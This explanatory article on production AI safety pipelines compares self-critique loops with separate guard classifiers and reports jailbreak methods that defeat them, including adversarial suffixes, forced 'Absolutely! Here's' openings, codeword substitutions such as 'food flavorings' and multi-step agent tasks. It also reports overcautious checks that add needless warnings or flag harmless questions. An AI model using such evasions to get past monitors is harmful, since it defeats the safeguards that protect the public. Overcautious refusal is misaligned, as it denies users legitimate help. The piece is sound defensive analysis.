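# Critique-and-revise loops and separate classifiers in production AI safety pipelines

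## The two ways of checking a model's answer

A company that offers a large language model to the public usually wants to keep some answers from reaching users, such as working instructions for a weapon or a cyberattack. It can check for these answers in two ways. The first is self-review, in which the model that wrote the answer, called the generator, also judges it. The full version of self-review is a critique-and-revise loop, in which the generator drafts an answer, criticises the draft against written rules and rewrites it before release. A shorter version, self-assessment, only judges the conversation, without rewriting anything. The second way is to use a separate classifier, or guard model, to score a prompt, an answer or both for harm.

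Companies and researchers have published far more about classifiers than about loops that rewrite answers on live traffic, which skews any comparison. Attackers have spent thousands of hours looking for weak points in classifiers, and a small number of reported failures in loops may only mean that few people have looked for them.

### One message through the pipeline

Suppose a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. An input check first reads the request and admits or rejects it. If the request passes, the generator writes an answer, which may be a refusal, and an output check then releases or blocks that answer. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety framework for small language models, uses the same two checks and adds two stages between them, one to route the request by intent and one to retrieve evidence. The operator keeps the rules for every stage in a configuration outside the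 generator, so they can be changed without retraining.

Most production deployments now use guard models to check both the user's input and the model's output, according to *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which presents a small output classifier. An input check alone misses requests that look acceptable in isolation, such as those in a conversation that escalates over many turns, a role-play that drifts, or an attack whose meaning becomes clear only once the model starts answering. Most chat products stream the answer word by word, so an output classifier that waits for the full text may flag harmful content after the user has read it.

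Some checks run after the user has received the answer. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes real-time classifiers on inputs and outputs, followed by offline monitoring of the same traffic. The offline classifiers can be stronger because no user is waiting for them. They run too late to block an answer, but they can show which attacks people are using, and the company can then adjust the real-time checks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before GPT-6 Astra was released, describes a similar set of layers against cyber abuse, consisting of trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection.

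The refusals in that list come from safety training, which already stops many attacks, though how many depends on the model and the type of attack. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of them on its own and 95.6% with classifiers on its input and output. OpenAI reports that Astra on its own refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies used different attacks, so the difference between 14% and 91.5% doesn't measure progress.

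An attacker can get past a model that refuses 91.5% of the time by trying again. If each of twenty attempts had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about five times in six. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the next. Still, retries are a serious enough threat that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test that allows a set number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI ran the card's jailbreak tests on the model alone and cautions that they measure only one of several layers of protection.

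An added check, whether a classifier or a self-review step, protects only the traffic that passes through it, and someone has to connect it. Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Safety training, by contrast, is stored in the generator's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so it remains in place wherever the model is used.

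### Three questions that sort the designs

"Self-review" and "separate classifier" are imprecise terms. People building or evaluating a check learn more by asking which model's weights the judge uses, what input it receives, and what happens after it flags an answer.

The model that does the judging limits what the check can recognise. *Prefix Probing* (2025) points out that methods built on a model's own responses or internal features depend on that model's own safety ability. To estimate this limit, the researchers prompted the model directly for a risk label, a probability, the risk categories and a brief reason in a fixed format. A separate classifier does not depend on the answering model's safety ability, but its own may be lower, because operators tend to choose small models for the job and a small model may not understand the chemistry in a large model's answer.

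What the judge receives can matter more than how good it is. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested classifiers on 6,998 pairs of prompt and answer, of which 3.6% were harmful. Given the prompt alone, the best classifier scored 0.052 on a measure of ranking quality where random guessing would score about 0.036. Almost all of its performance came from reading the answer. The study did not include a classifier trained only on prompts, which might have done better. *HaloGuard 2.0* seems to point the other way. It reports that harmful answers in the usual test collections almost always start out harmful, so a guard that reads only the prompt can score well. Both findings can be true if the collections differ, and a builder should find out which kind a vendor's benchmark resembles.

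Reading only the answer can also miss harmful content. Attackers have told a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", so that the answer looks like cooking advice unless it is read with the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of its newer safeguards, describes this attack and counters it with an exchange classifier, a separate classifier that reads the answer together with its prompt. A judge can also read the generator's activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes while it writes, instead of the text. A very small classifier of this kind is called an activation probe.

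A pipeline can respond to a flag in other ways than blocking. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) lets each stage of its pipeline block, allow or escalate to a stronger stage. In *SAFENUDGE*, Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich (2025) insert a hidden sentence into a half-written answer to steer the rest towards safe content. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at one point handed flagged users to a less capable model, and the reporter of Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* found that the question "What is protein?" was enough to trigger this. How many mistakes are tolerable in a check depends on what happens after a flag. In the production system of Cunningham and colleagues, a probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal. If every escalation had been a refusal, users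 would have seen about 110 times as many refusals. This arrangement, in which a check that needs little compute runs on everything and a more compute-intensive one runs only on what the first finds suspicious, is called a cascade.

The table places five common designs on this grid.

| Design | Whose weights judge | What the judge receives | What usually follows a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full critique-and-revise loop | The generator's | The whole conversation, the draft and the written rules | The generator rewrites the draft |
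| Verdict-only self-assessment | The generator's | The whole conversation, in the same context | The system blocks, escalates or logs |
| Second call to the same model in a fresh context | The generator's, with new instructions | Whatever the operator passes on | The system blocks, escalates or asks for a new answer |
| Activation probe | A few new weights on top of the generator's | The generator's activations | The system escalates or blocks |
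| Separate text classifier | Another model's | Prompt, answer or both, as text | The system blocks or escalates |

The rows form a range with no clear dividing line. A second call in a fresh context, for example, uses the generator's weights, but an operator would build it much like a separate classifier, to take in an exchange and return a verdict. The operator must also decide whether to show the judge the user's prompt. Including the prompt exposes the judge to any manipulative text in it, but without the prompt the judge cannot tell what "food flavorings" stands for.

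The activation probe is harder still to assign. Its own weights are new, but everything it reads is the generator's computation. *Safe responses matter* (2026) offers another design of this type, in which classifiers on several of the generator's layers vote and the system releases the answer if more than half of them rate it safe. Other systems blend the two sides outright. *SafeLLM* (2025) prompts a model to label generated text as harmless or harmful, takes the probability of "harmful" and averages it with an external classifier's score *P*<sub>toxic</sub>:

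score = α · *P*<sub>toxic</sub> + (1 − α) · *P*<sub>LLM</sub>

Here α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the external check. *SafeLLM* uses the score to remove harmful knowledge from a model, not to screen live traffic, but the formula could be used for either. Anthropic's production system combines scores in a comparable way on live traffic. For any exchange that the probe escalates, it gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the separate classifier a weight of 0.45.

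A separate classifier can also come from the same family as the model it guards. In that system, Anthropic fine-tuned the classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5 to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model in the same family. The two have different weights but may share much of their training.

### Where critique and revision came from

The critique-and-revise loop began as a way to produce training data. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness but not for harmlessness. In their worked example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. A fixed instruction then tells the model to identify ways in which its last answer was harmful, and it responds that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. Another instruction asks it to rewrite the answer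 without the harmful content, and the new answer advises against the idea. The researchers then paired the rewrite with the original question, as though the model had answered that way from the start.

They did this for 182,831 prompts, 42,496 of them written by people and the rest by a model. Each prompt went through four rounds of critique and revision, each using one of 16 written principles chosen at random. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites from all rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful answers, and trained it further with reinforcement learning on AI-generated comparisons. The critique loop runs only during training, so the company pays for it once and the finished model answers users in one pass.

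A loop on live traffic runs the same steps for a different purpose, so only some of the 2022 results carry over, and only as hints, though people often cite them as if they covered both uses. The first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and later ones helped less. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, while pure helpfulness scores fell. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and in large models a direct rewrite did about as well as a rewrite after a critique. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. A builder who wants a live loop to use less compute could reasonably try leaving the critiques out.

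The size of the improvement does not carry over to production. The first drafts in the 2022 study came from a model with no harmlessness training, so they contained a lot of harmful content to remove. A production generator has already been through safety training, and the drafts that still need repair are mostly those where that training failed, often because an attacker worked to make it fail. The people who wrote prompts for the study were only trying to get a harmful first answer from the model and had no critique step to defeat.

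The shared term "constitution" adds to the confusion. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also start from a constitution, a list of principles that, for example, allows recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas. Anthropic uses the list to generate synthetic examples and trains separate classifiers on them. The model that writes the answers never reviews them itself.

### Four measures and one example

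Suppose testers make ten jailbreak attempts. The generator refuses six and writes a harmful answer to the other four. The testers then run a check on those four answers and on five harmless answers to ordinary questions. The harmful answers score 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. The harmless ones score 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The system blocks any answer that scores above 0.5.

Recall is the share of harmful items that the check flags, here three of four, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here one of five, or 20%. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain a harmful answer. One of the ten attempts succeeds, so the rate is 10%, compared with 40% for the generator alone.

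AUROC measures how well the scores rank harmful answers above harmless ones, regardless of the threshold. It is the share of all pairs of one harmful and one harmless answer in which the harmful answer has the higher score. Here that is 17 of 20 pairs, or 0.85. Chance would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.25, recall rises to 100% and the attack success rate falls to zero, but the false-positive rate doubles to 40%, while the AUROC stays at 0.85 because the ranking hasn't changed.

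Real classifiers show the same trade-off. Among the small classifiers that Fonseca and colleagues trained on a model's internal states, a boosted-tree model had a recall of 0.98, and 80% of what it flagged was unsafe. A logistic regression had a lower recall, 0.94, but 89% of what it flagged was unsafe.

Harmful requests are rare in live traffic, so even a low false-positive rate can make most flags wrong. If 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, a check with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate catches 90 of them but also flags about 1,000 harmless exchanges, so only about one flag in twelve is right. A high AUROC is weak evidence of good performance at so strict a setting. Cunningham and colleagues therefore fix the threshold first and then compare attack success rates. In most of their tests, they set the threshold so that a classifier flags 0.1% of a public collection of user conversations.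 Operators of live systems often report a flag rate, the share of all traffic that the system stops, which approximates the false-positive rate only when nearly all traffic is harmless.

Recall and attack success rate also depend on how harm is judged. *Constitutional Classifiers++* counts an answer as harmful if it meets at least half as many points of a grading rubric as an unguarded model's answer would. A stricter or looser cut-off would change the results. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared two AI judges from different model families. Their verdicts agreed closely on whether a model had refused too much but differed substantially on whether it had given harmful help. Attack success rates from different judges may therefore differ even if the defences are equally good.

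## Building a self-review step

A self-review step can be as small as one question the system asks the generator after each answer, or as large as a full critique-and-revise loop that holds the answer back until it passes. Most of the experiments described below date from 2023 and 2024, and many used models of about seven billion parameters, far weaker than the ones companies serve today. The results are therefore better evidence of where a loop fails than of how often it will fail.

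### The loop, step by step

On live traffic, a full loop would run like this:

1. The generator drafts an answer, and the system holds it back from the user.
2. The system gives the generator the conversation, the draft and the written rules, and asks which rules the draft breaks and where.
3. If the critique finds no breach, the system releases the draft and the loop ends.
4. If it finds one, the generator rewrites the draft to mend the faults and keeps the rest.
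5. The system checks the rewrite as it checked the draft. If the rewrite passes, the system releases it. If it fails, the loop returns to step 4 with the new critique, up to a fixed number of rounds.
6. When the rounds run out, the system stops rewriting and sends a fallback, such as a refusal that someone wrote in advance.

The last two steps are there because rewrites sometimes fail. Kim, Yuk and Cho (2024), in *Break the Breakout*, ran a similar loop on 619 jailbreak prompts, collecting 2,623 drafts from each model. In two of the models, which had little safety training, one round of critique and revision cut the attack success rate from 74.1% to 2.0% (Starling) and from 79.7% to 5.3% (Zephyr). The rate kept falling until about the fourth round, then levelled off above zero.

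Those numbers make self-review look more effective than it is, because the generator did not decide which drafts needed work. A separate model trained to score harm sent only the drafts it rated harmful into the loop and also scored the revisions, so any harm it missed counted as safe. Without a fixed opening, the two models' critiques sometimes identified no problem in a harmful draft because it did what the user had asked. Kim and colleagues therefore started every critique with the words "The problem with this response is that". This opening also makes a model criticize good answers, so it is safe to use only when something else has already established that the draft is bad.

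In most of the remaining failures, the critique was correct but the rewrite was still harmful. In one example, the user had ordered the model to begin with "Absolutely! Here's" and explain how to make a bomb. The model noted in its critique that bomb-making is illegal, but its rewrite used the same opening and gave the recipe again, because the jailbreak was still in the prompt and the model still followed it. Kim and colleagues addressed this by wrapping the user's prompt and the draft in JSON, a format for structured data, so that the model treated them as material to work on. With that change, attack success after one round was 0.5% for Starling and 1.8% for Zephyr.

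The pipeline should mark whatever the user wrote as data before passing it to the critique and revision steps. It should also have a fallback ready, because a correct verdict is worth acting on even if the model can't produce a good rewrite.

### How many rounds to allow

Each extra round uses more compute and gives a harmful answer another chance to pass the check. Suppose an attack is strong enough that every rewrite comes out harmful, and the check misses one harmful answer in ten. If the misses are independent, a harmful answer gets out 19% of the time with one rewrite allowed, 41% with four and 65% with nine. As with repeated jailbreak attempts, real misses are not independent, so the true rise is slower. Still, Kim and colleagues got most of their improvement from the first round, so a limit of one or two rounds seems sensible.

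The same arithmetic applies to a simpler design that discards a flagged answer and draws a new one. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a study with live participants in which a separate classifier, OpenAI's moderation model, checked every reply before it was shown, and flagged replies were replaced with new ones until one passed. That is probably fine for volunteers who are not trying to break the system. Under attack, sampling until something passes selects for harmful answers that the checker misses.

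### Where and when to ask

The generator can check its own output before it answers, in a later turn of the same conversation, or in a fresh context that contains only what the operator provides.

The simplest change is to add a line to the prompt telling the model to do a safety check before it answers. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) tested harmless tasks in which the user supplies harmful text to work on. When the models were told to do a safety check first, the rate of harmful responses fell below 5% on several older models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo. Telling these models to skip the check made little difference compared with not mentioning it, which suggests that they were not checking by default. They could recognise harmful text but often did the task without checking for it.

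A check that runs before the model answers can't catch something that appears only in the answer. The accuracy of a check that runs afterwards depends a good deal on whether the prompt puts the question before or after the text being checked. In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers each from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, then used a fresh model instance to classify each answer as harmful or harmless. With the question first, Llama 2 wrongly flagged 42% of its own harmless answers, including one on how to open a spreadsheet. With the question last, it flagged 9%. Recall was 96% with the question first and 98% with it last.

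Llama 2 wrongly flagged far more of GPT-3.5's harmless answers than its own, 38% even with the question last. The gap might come from self-attribution bias, where a model judges its own text more leniently, or from differences between the two sets of answers. The high recall also calls for some caution, because the researchers hand-picked explicitly harmful answers from Llama 2, which left few borderline cases in the test, and no attacker was trying to fool the judge.

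A fresh context lets the operator choose what the judge sees. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (Brown, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared judges that saw only the user's prompt, only the answer, or both. The researchers added a suffix to 100 harmful requests, a string of odd-looking text tuned by an algorithm to break the model's refusals. Vicuna-7B, an open model, complied with 95% of them. With a judge in place, attack success fell to nearly zero in all three settings, whether the judge was Vicuna or another model.

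Part of that success may have come from the suffix looking strange. Judges that saw only the prompt passed nearly all of 100 harmless requests. When the researchers attached the tuned suffix to the same requests, GPT-4 rejected 68% of them, and Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3 rejected every one. Brown and colleagues note that it is unclear what a model should do with such inputs. But a judge that reacts to odd text will do worse against a jailbreak in fluent English.

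Later results are more mixed. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025) includes a self-examination defence among its baselines. On one model, it cut average success across seven jailbreak methods from 74% to 25%. On two others, average success with the defence was 29% and 7%. Results varied widely between attacks. On the first model, self-examination cut the success of AutoDAN, an automated attack, from 96% to 2%, but that of CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task, only from 96% to 86%. The researchers' own method, which also relies on the model's ability to recognise harm, brought the average on that model down to 5% and stopped CodeAttack completely. The model could evidently do better than it did with plain self-examination, so a builder should try several ways of asking before concluding that a generator can't judge itself.

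Asking the follow-up question in the same conversation takes little extra compute because the model can reuse the KV cache, the stored computation for text it has already read. It also puts the question last, which Phute and colleagues' result supports. The drawback is that any jailbreak in the conversation is still there when the model judges.

### When a rewrite makes a good answer worse

Unlike a verdict, a rewrite changes the answer. The change may improve it, but it may also make a good answer vaguer or fill it with warnings.

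Kim and colleagues found that helpfulness scores rose for one model and fell for another. A model trained to score helpfulness gave Zephyr's safe answers an average of 5.01 without the loop and 5.44 with it, while Starling's average fell from 4.47 to 4.18. The first average in each pair covers drafts that were safe from the start, and the second covers harmful drafts that the loop had repaired, so the comparison doesn't show how the loop would affect an answer that was already safe. After one round, over half of Starling's answers contained none of the usual refusal phrases, yet only 2% were rated harmful. The loop seems to have turned many harmful drafts into safe answers other than standard refusals, which simply blocking the drafts could not have done.

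A review step can also do damage by being too cautious. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a language-model gate that can block content, rewrite it or add caveats. In a test of 56 synthetic cases, each run three times, the gate never accepted unsafe content without qualification, and 80.4% of the outcomes were appropriate. In 19.0%, the gate was unnecessarily cautious without blocking anything, often because it added warnings to content that was already safe. In one run, it blocked something it should have let through. The kind of outcome varied across the three runs in 13 of the 56 cases, so a builder who tests each case only once will miss some of what users will see.

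A self-review step can also lower performance outside safety tests. In *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, self-examination lowered some scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with little objectionable content. Because tests made up only of attacks won't reveal this damage, developers should run the loop on a large sample of ordinary, harmless conversations and have people compare the answers before and after revision.

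### Folding the loop into the model's reasoning

Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, can do some of the loop's work in a single pass. OpenAI trained its o-series models to do this with a method called deliberative alignment. The model learns the text of the rules in training and recalls the relevant ones while it reasons, whereas the operator of a loop gives the model the rules each time.

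OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the training in four steps. OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without safety data. It then puts the relevant safety rules into the model's instructions, collects chains of thought and answers that refer to those rules, and deletes the rules from the instructions. Next, it fine-tunes the model on these examples so that the model learns to recall the rules without being shown them. Finally, it uses reinforcement learning, in which a second model, given the rules, scores the answers.

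In OpenAI's example, a user sends a request in a simple letter-substitution code and tells the model to respond without printing the decoded message. In its chain of thought, the model decodes the message, a request for a payment method that the police can't trace. It identifies the code as an attempt to get around the policy, works through the relevant rule and refuses. In the six-step loop, the model would have written an answer to the coded request before looking for the problem.

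OpenAI contrasts the method with two older ones. In Constitutional AI, the model never learns the text of the principles behind its training data. In Self-Refine, a general method for improving answers through feedback, the model follows a fixed sequence of prompts and has no learned rules. OpenAI reports that o1, its first reasoning model, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests. The two models differ in much more than this training, so this comparison isn't enough to determine how much of the gain comes from the rules.

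Other researchers have made the method easier to copy. *STAR-1* (2025) provides about 1,000 training examples and written policies for eight categories of harm, each with an objective and rules for responding. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) uses a stronger reasoning model to write the examples and trains a weaker one on them. Larger teacher models produced safer examples, so a company with a small generator could make it somewhat safer by training it on a larger model's examples.

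One pass is convenient for an operator, but it leaves out parts of the loop. It produces no separate verdict for the system to log or act on, and nothing checks the finished answer. The rules are also in the weights, so changing them permanently requires more training, whereas the operator of a loop can edit a text file. And a model that reasons mostly about the request may judge it correctly and still write too much detail. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) addresses this last problem by training the model on the safety of its output instead of on a yes-or-no decision about the prompt. The model can then answer a biology question, for instance, in general terms and leave out the dangerous details. This training improves the first draft, and an operator can still run any of the other checks on it.

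### What companies run

The best-documented case of self-review on live traffic is Anthropic's, which assesses conversations but does not rewrite responses. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes the step, which has run since June 2026. After each response, the system appends a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether it refused the request, and adds a one-sentence explanation.

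Zhang and colleagues build on earlier work in which models monitor themselves, including Self-Guard and OpenAI's work on confessions (Joglekar et al., 2025). Self-Guard trains a model to label its own answers as harmful or harmless. In the confessions work, a model answers and then reports whether it followed its instructions. Like self-assessment, both methods report on the answer without changing it.

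At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The stronger classifier is itself a prompted language model, so these figures measure agreement between two models. They don't show how many of the conversations the stronger classifier flagged were really harmful, or how many harmful conversations both models missed. A harmful conversation that self-assessment flags but the stronger classifier misses counts as a false positive. Such cases may well exist, since Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

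A news report from China, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), gives more detail on how Anthropic trained the step. A more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments, which Claude then learned to reproduce. Training counted only errors on the assessment, not on the conversation, so that Claude would learn to judge harmful material without learning to write it. Reinforcement learning then rewarded, among other things, the right format, the right category of harm and a priority score close to Mythos Preview's. Claude is likely to miss whatever Mythos Preview fails to recognise. If the stronger classifier in the 78% comparison misses the same things, the comparison can't reveal them.

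Self-assessment depends heavily on how capable the generator is. According to 凤凰网, the smallest of four models that Anthropic tested caught about 16% of violations at a 1% false-positive rate, and the largest caught 96%. That is well above Fable 5's 78%, so the two tests probably used different conversations. But recall rose steeply with size across the four models, so a company with a small generator shouldn't expect Anthropic's results. The researchers also removed all training examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud, and recall on those harms barely fell. Claude apparently used a general understanding of harm rather than just memorising the categories.

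The same step did poorly as a live block, reducing attack success only from 79% to 54%. According to the article, this is because a block shows attackers at once which wording triggered it, so they can rephrase until something works. Another likely reason for the gap between this result and the 94% is that many people who misuse the model don't try to hide it. Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment out of the user's sight, groups the flags by organisation every night, and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in a day to its safety team. This makes a single false flag matter less, which is important because a 1% false-positive rate produces 10,000 false flags for every million harmless conversations. According to the same article, the system traced more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse to one business customer, which Anthropic reported to the US authorities'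 clearing house for such cases. In September, it also exposed a group that was using Claude Code to automate investment scams.

The team behind GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's chatbot for questions about government services, chose to check each answer before the user sees it. *Output guardrails* (2024), the team's decision record, describes the choice. Testers had provoked problem answers that the team didn't think better prompts could prevent. The team considered one model call for each rule, a single call with all the rules combined, and a fine-tuned model. Separate calls would have been easier to inspect and adjust, but slower and more expensive. Partly to meet the deadline for a live pilot, the team chose a single call to GPT-4o after each answer, with one standard message for the user if the answer fails the check. They accepted that some bad answers would get through in a closed pilot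 and planned to watch the false-positive rate.

The record doesn't include the name of the model that writes the answers. If GPT-4o also wrote them, the check was self-review in a fresh context. Otherwise, GPT-4o served as a separate classifier. Developers who don't want to write such a check can use toolkits for parts of the loop. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails includes a self-check that prompts a model to judge whether an answer breaks the operator's policy, and Guardrails AI can send a failed answer back to the model for another try.

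*Bloom* (2025) reports a small field study of an exercise-coaching app that checked its messages to real users and rewrote any that were flagged. In May and June 2025, 26 people used the version with a language model for four weeks. GPT-4o wrote the coach's messages. Five prompts then checked each message, each for a different kind of harm that the researchers had identified with experts, such as encouraging someone to exercise through an injury or reinforcing an eating disorder. Each check returned a verdict and a reason. If any check flagged a message, another prompt rewrote it using the reasons and the conversation so far, and the app sent the new version.

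The researchers tested these prompts on written examples before the study, and the checks caught at least 96% of harmful messages. After one rewrite, the checks still flagged 1.15% of the harmful messages in a set of 400 examples, half of them harmful, and about 0.2% in a smaller set written by outsiders. Because the same checks graded the rewrites, any kind of harm they could not detect would have counted as repaired. Their precision on the larger set was 0.89, which implies false alarms on about 12% of the harmless messages. The rate in real use was probably lower, because the researchers had deliberately made many of those examples hard. But if the 12% rate held and one message in a hundred were harmful, about twelve of every thirteen rewrites would change a harmless message.

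## Building a separate classifier

The simplest separate classifier is an existing model prompted to judge whether an exchange is harmful. Training a classifier takes more work, but trained classifiers did better in Anthropic's tests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al.) compared classifiers fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku with a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model. The fine-tuned classifiers stopped more jailbreaks and blocked fewer ordinary conversations, even when Sonnet's prompt included 32 solved examples.

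Those classifiers and their 2026 successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, show most of the steps in building such a check, although Anthropic omitted some details from the 2025 account for security reasons.

### Writing the rules

Building the classifier starts with the constitution, which lists content to block and content to allow. Sharma and colleagues published the constitution they used for chemical weapons. Its list of harmful content covers obtaining, producing, formulating and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and getting around the controls on their sale.

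The list of harmless content is much longer. It includes ordinary chemistry, such as how soap or batteries work, and everyday requests unrelated to chemistry, such as making a sandwich. It also includes harmful requests from other fields, such as counterfeiting money or hacking into a hospital, which the chemical-weapons classifier should let through for other safeguards to handle.

Listing what to allow helps the classifier catch attacks. An operator must set the threshold high enough that few harmless conversations exceed it. If the classifier gives high scores to innocent chemistry questions, the operator has to raise the threshold, and more harmful answers fall below it. In Anthropic's tests, adding training examples based on the list of harmless content improved robustness by over 40%. Leaving out any one of the list's three parts made the classifiers worse.

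A classifier flags only what its rules cover, so a company needs new rules for each kind of misuse it wants to stop. According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic describes the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 as an extension of its earlier work. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

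### Turning the rules into training examples

Anthropic generates most of the examples with a "helpful-only" model, a language model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. The model writes requests for every category in the constitution, then writes harmful and harmless answers to each. Each prompt specifies whether the text should be harmful or harmless, so every example comes with a label.

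Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses or goes off topic. If refusals were labeled "harmful", the classifier would learn to flag them, so another prompted model removes them. The pipeline then creates variations of the remaining examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the instructions around them and applying known jailbreak techniques, often several at once. Anthropic adds a pool of harmless conversations collected from contractors rather than users.

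A model can also invent new attacks from descriptions of known ones. Sharma and colleagues found that poor attacks can make a classifier worse, and they recommend keeping only those that get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. They left this kind of data out of the later chemical-weapons classifiers because the supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden categories.

Generated data covers only the harms that someone listed and the disguises that someone thought to apply. To test whether its classifiers could handle other attacks, Anthropic held back 5,681 jailbreak attempts built from techniques it had not used to make the training data. The classifiers stopped most of them. This is good evidence that they learned more than the specific techniques in their training data, but the company's own researchers also devised many of the techniques in the test.

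### Scoring an answer while it streams

The 2025 system had an input classifier for the prompt and an output classifier for the answer. For the input classifier, Anthropic wrapped the prompt in a short description of the task and trained a language model to complete the text with a verdict. Anthropic started from a base model, which has learned to predict text but hasn't been trained as an assistant. Assistant models made worse classifiers, probably because they had already learned a broader definition of what counts as harmful. Larger classifiers and more training data improved the results.

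The output classifier has to judge the answer while it streams, so Anthropic adds a small layer that turns the classifier's internal state into a score after every token (a word fragment, the unit models read and write). Having the classifier complete a sentence with its verdict was somewhat more accurate for answers too, but the added layer made streaming simpler.

The HaloGuard models changed in the same way. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reads only the prompt and writes out a label. Writing a label after every token of an answer would multiply the compute by the length of the label, so *HaloGuard 2.0* uses a scoring layer, which classifies every partial answer in a single pass.

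Scoring partial answers makes training harder. Each training label covers a whole answer, whereas the classifier has to judge a beginning without knowing how it ends. Sharma and colleagues wanted the classifier's prediction at each point to be the highest score so far, since a system that has stopped an answer can't take the decision back. But then only the highest-scoring token contributes to learning, which can make training unstable. They began with each token's own score *s*<sub>t</sub> and gradually shifted to the maximum:

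prediction at token t = (1 − ω) · *s*<sub>t</sub> + ω · (highest score up to token t)

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

Anthropic tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit was an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on a public collection of longer user conversations.

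An output classifier can correctly flag a harmful answer but do so too late. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, 117 answers already contained harmful information when the classifier stopped them. The software around the classifier can add to the delay. During human testing of an earlier version, one report looked like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after a flag. Builders should therefore test attacks on the whole pipeline as well as the classifier.

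### Reading the prompt and answer together

The 2025 output classifier evaluated answers without the prompt. In later tests, attackers split up or disguised harmful material so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful by itself. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one exchange classifier. It processes the prompt first and then the answer in small batches of tokens, keeping the prompt in context throughout. Anthropic didn't need a new training method, because its existing input classifier worked well when it continued past the prompt to process the answer.

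Testers found about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt in the exchange classifier (2 in 226,000 attempts) as in the older pair (13 in 695,000). The difference could be chance, because at the older pair's rate they would have found only about four weaknesses in 226,000 attempts. The exchange classifier also used a larger model to read answers, which raised compute by half and may explain some of the improvement. The "food flavorings" attack is a better reason to adopt the design than these test results.

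The problem gets worse with agents, which use a model to run commands and edit files over many steps. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding et al., 2026) contains 2,653 tasks whose steps each look legitimate but together do harm, such as leaking passwords or installing a backdoor. In a typical task, the agent has to fix a broken program, and the only fix that works is harmful.

The researchers gave four guard models only the task descriptions. Given just the first step, no guard flagged more than 5% of the tasks. Given all the steps joined together, Llama Guard 3 flagged 27%, and three versions of Qwen3Guard flagged 15% to 17%. The largest Qwen3Guard had about thirteen times as many parameters as the smallest and did no better, so the guards' training examples are a more likely cause of the low rates than their size.

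The guards had no access to the commands the agents ran or to the output. The test therefore shows how little a check on requests can catch in this setting, and a classifier that follows the agent's actions might do much better. But the guards missed most of the harm even when the steps were joined to give them the whole request. To protect an agent, a builder probably needs training examples in which the harm builds up over several steps.

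### Reading the generator's activations

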